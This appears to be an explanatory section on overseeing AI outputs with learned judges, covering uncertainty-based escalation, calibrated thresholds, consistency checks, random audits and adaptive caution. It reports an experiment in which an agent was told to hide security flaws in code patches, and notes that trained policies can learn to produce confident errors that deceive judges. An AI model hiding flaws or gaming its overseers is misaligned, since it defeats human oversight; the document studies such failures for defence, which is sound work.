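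The saving in computation depends on having a measure of uncertainty that picks out errors. One possibility is the spread of a prediction over the value bins described earlier. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a fast reward model to compare two answers and estimated its uncertainty from how far the pair lay from its training data. They sent the most uncertain pairs to a slower language model that reasons before choosing. On two benchmarks, the fast model was less accurate on pairs with higher uncertainty, and sending those pairs to the slower judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number at random.

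Xu and colleagues deliberately ignore a different kind of uncertainty. If people are evenly split between two answers, the fast model should give each a probability of about 50 per cent, and checking with a slower judge may not help. More reasoning or a search is more likely to help when the model is uncertain because its training data contained nothing similar.

Simply asking a language model how confident it is works poorly. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4-turbo choose between pairs of chatbot answers. Its choices matched the majority view of human annotators 72 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because it was overconfident. A randomly chosen correct verdict had a 55 per cent chance of receiving higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, compared with 50 per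 cent if confidence were assigned at random.

Averaging the model's probabilities over five prompts, each with examples of a different annotator's choices, gave better estimates. This cut the average difference to about 10 points and raised the 55 per cent to 72. Even at 72 per cent, many errors would remain among the confident verdicts.

### Setting the threshold from labelled cases

Jung and colleagues also show how to choose the confidence threshold above which to trust a judge. They start with a few hundred human-labeled cases and a very strict threshold. At each threshold, they count how often the judge disagrees with the human labels on the cases that pass, and calculate an upper limit on its true disagreement rate. They keep lowering the threshold as long as that limit stays within the target.

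Suppose the target is at most 10 per cent disagreement, with 90 per cent confidence. If 200 cases pass a threshold and the judge is wrong on 12 of them, the upper confidence limit is about 9 per cent, so the threshold is acceptable. With 15 errors, the observed rate is only 7.5 per cent, but the limit is about 10.5 per cent, so the threshold is too low.

They applied this to a chain of three judges that chose the better of two summaries. Mistral-7B passed its low-confidence cases to GPT-3.5, which passed its own to GPT-4-turbo. The target was to agree with people at least 90 per cent of the time, and the chain met it in 90.8 per cent of runs over 1,000 random divisions of the data. The chain gave verdicts on 55.7 per cent of the cases, more than half of them from the two cheaper models. It left the rest unjudged because GPT-4-turbo's confidence was also too low. When the researchers instead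 accepted GPT-4-turbo's verdict whenever the model gave it a probability of at least 90 per cent, GPT-4-turbo judged far more cases but met the target in only 42 per cent of runs.

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. It also applies only to the average over all trusted verdicts, so the judge can be wrong much more often about one kind of case. And the guarantee is of agreement with people, who can be wrong too, particularly about work whose faults show up only later.

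### Looking for contradictions

A contradiction can expose an error even when nobody knows the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested chess evaluations on pairs of positions that ought to have the same value. For example, rotating the board should not change the value of a position without pawns or castling. A position should also keep about the same value after the best move, since the value already assumes good play.

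They tested Leela with 400 simulations per position. The table gives the share of positions in which two matching evaluations, on Leela's scale from −1 to +1, differed by more than each amount:

| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected, no pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after Leela's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
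| Before and after the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| White and Black swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare but can be serious. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at zero because White could now force mate.

The recommended-move check also shows roughly how much a small search helps. With a single simulation, which is equivalent to using the network alone, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 11.2 per cent of positions. This fell to 0.5 per cent with 100 simulations and 0.03 per cent with 3,200. Most of the gain in consistency therefore came from the first 100 simulations, although consistent evaluations can still be wrong.

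Overseers can run similar checks on a learned judge by rewording a claim, swapping the order of two answers, or scoring a plan again after its first step. They can then search the cases in which the verdicts disagree. In the earlier example, getting one extra verdict on each of the 10,000 cases adds only 1% of the work of searching them all.

A judge can pass every consistency check and still be wrong, as one that scores every position 0 would be. The material count is almost as consistent when White and Black swap sides, yet it overrates the queen's capture of the knight in the small tree. The recommended-move check would expose that mistake, because the score jumps from 0 to +3 when White takes the knight. That check looks one ply ahead, whereas changing the colours or wording gives no information about later moves.

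Fixing one kind of contradiction may not fix others. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not, the sum differed from 1 by more than 0.2 in 10.9 per cent of cases. Telling the model to consider both questions together cut this to 2.9 per cent. But rewording a question then changed the forecast by more than 0.2 in 17.3 per cent of cases, up from 12.5 per cent. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may contradict themselves less. Training a judge to pass a fixed set of checks could still leave other kinds of contradiction unfixed.

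### Random audits

A random audit doesn't depend on a warning sign from the judge, so it can find errors that are both confident and consistent. However, it takes many checks to find rare faults. The earlier formula for the number of attempts at a mathematics problem also gives the number of checks, with the frequency of the fault in place of the success rate. A 95 per cent chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases requires log(0.05) / log(0.999), or 2,995 checks. At the earlier prices, these cost almost 30 per cent as much as searching all 10,000 verdicts. If the reference judge recognises the fault only half the time, the number of checks roughly doubles to 5,990.

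Common errors take much less work to measure. In the earlier example, the 9,000 unsearched verdicts contain 200 errors, or 2.2 per cent. A random sample of 300 would contain about seven errors, and checking it would take another 3 per cent of the work needed to search everything. If the sample contained 30 errors, developers would know that the judge's confidence was no longer a good guide. If it contained none, they could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below about 1 per cent.

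### Thresholds that adjust during use

A threshold chosen from old cases can become too loose when the work changes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it after every action instead. For each possible action, several overseers give scores, and the program adds up how far those scores differ from the ones they give a safe fallback. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

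agent's own score − λ × total difference

The number λ sets how cautious the system is, and changes after each action:

new λ = old λ + step size × (loss − target)

With a step size of 0.3 and a target of 5 per cent, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the effect of one harmful one.

They prove that the average loss over n actions is at most

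target + (M / step size + 1) / n

when λ starts at zero. M is the level of λ at which the system always chooses the fallback. If M is 3, the limit after 300 actions is 8.7 per cent for a target of 5, and it approaches 5 as the number of actions grows. Unlike the guarantee of Jung and colleagues, this one holds even if an adversary picks the cases.

But it makes other strong assumptions. The fallback must never cause a loss, the overseers must score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback, and the system must receive feedback after each action on whether that action caused harm. Random errors in that feedback and short delays weaken the guarantee only a little. But if the feedback consistently misses a certain kind of harm, λ will not rise in response to it. If only a search can reveal the harm, the method would need a search after every action, so it would not reduce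 the number of searches.

The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. They never told it to do so in the least thorough patch, which served as the fallback. Ten overseers running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch alongside a few random files from the project. With a target of 5 per cent, the system chose a flawed patch 5.0 per cent of the time, compared with 55.0 per cent when it always took the most thorough patch.

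Hitting the target doesn't show that the overseers were good at spotting flaws, because λ would rise after each harmful choice even if their scores were nearly useless. The share of problems solved is more informative. The system solved 14.3 per cent, compared with 12.0 for the fallback and 29.0 for the most thorough patch. Using the most thorough patch for a randomly chosen one in 11 problems, and the fallback for the rest, would also give 5 per cent flawed patches and solve about 13.5 per cent. The overseers' scores therefore added less than one percentage point, or two or three problems out of 300.

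Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method suits long-run rates better than very rare catastrophes. A system that meets a target of one harmful action in 1,000 may still take an irreversible one.

### When the judged system produces confident errors

Uncertainty can stop being a useful trigger for search when developers train a policy against the judge, because training favours outputs that the judge overrates. Suppose that after such training 2,000 of the 10,000 verdicts are wrong, but only 100 of those errors are among the 1,000 least certain verdicts. Searching those 1,000 still takes 11 per cent as much computation as searching everything, but leaves 19 per cent of all verdicts wrong. If developers instead search every verdict below a fixed level of confidence, the number of searches may fall, and they could mistake this for an improvement in the policy.

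Contradictions can also become harder to find if the policy learns to produce work that the judge overrates however an overseer words the question. Ordinary testing tends to miss the worst contradictions. When Fluri and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to look for positions that Leela scored inconsistently, they found up to nine times as many large contradictions as with random positions.

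Random audits still work if overseers sample from the outputs that the policy submits, and selection can even make faults easier to find. In the earlier example of a judge that greatly overrates one output in 1,000, the top-rated output in a group of 1,000 is overrated about 63 per cent of the time. Checking three of these top-rated outputs gives a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault, while an audit of unselected outputs needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The reference judge still has to recognise the fault, and Liu, Yu and colleagues found that policies can learn to deceive that judge too.
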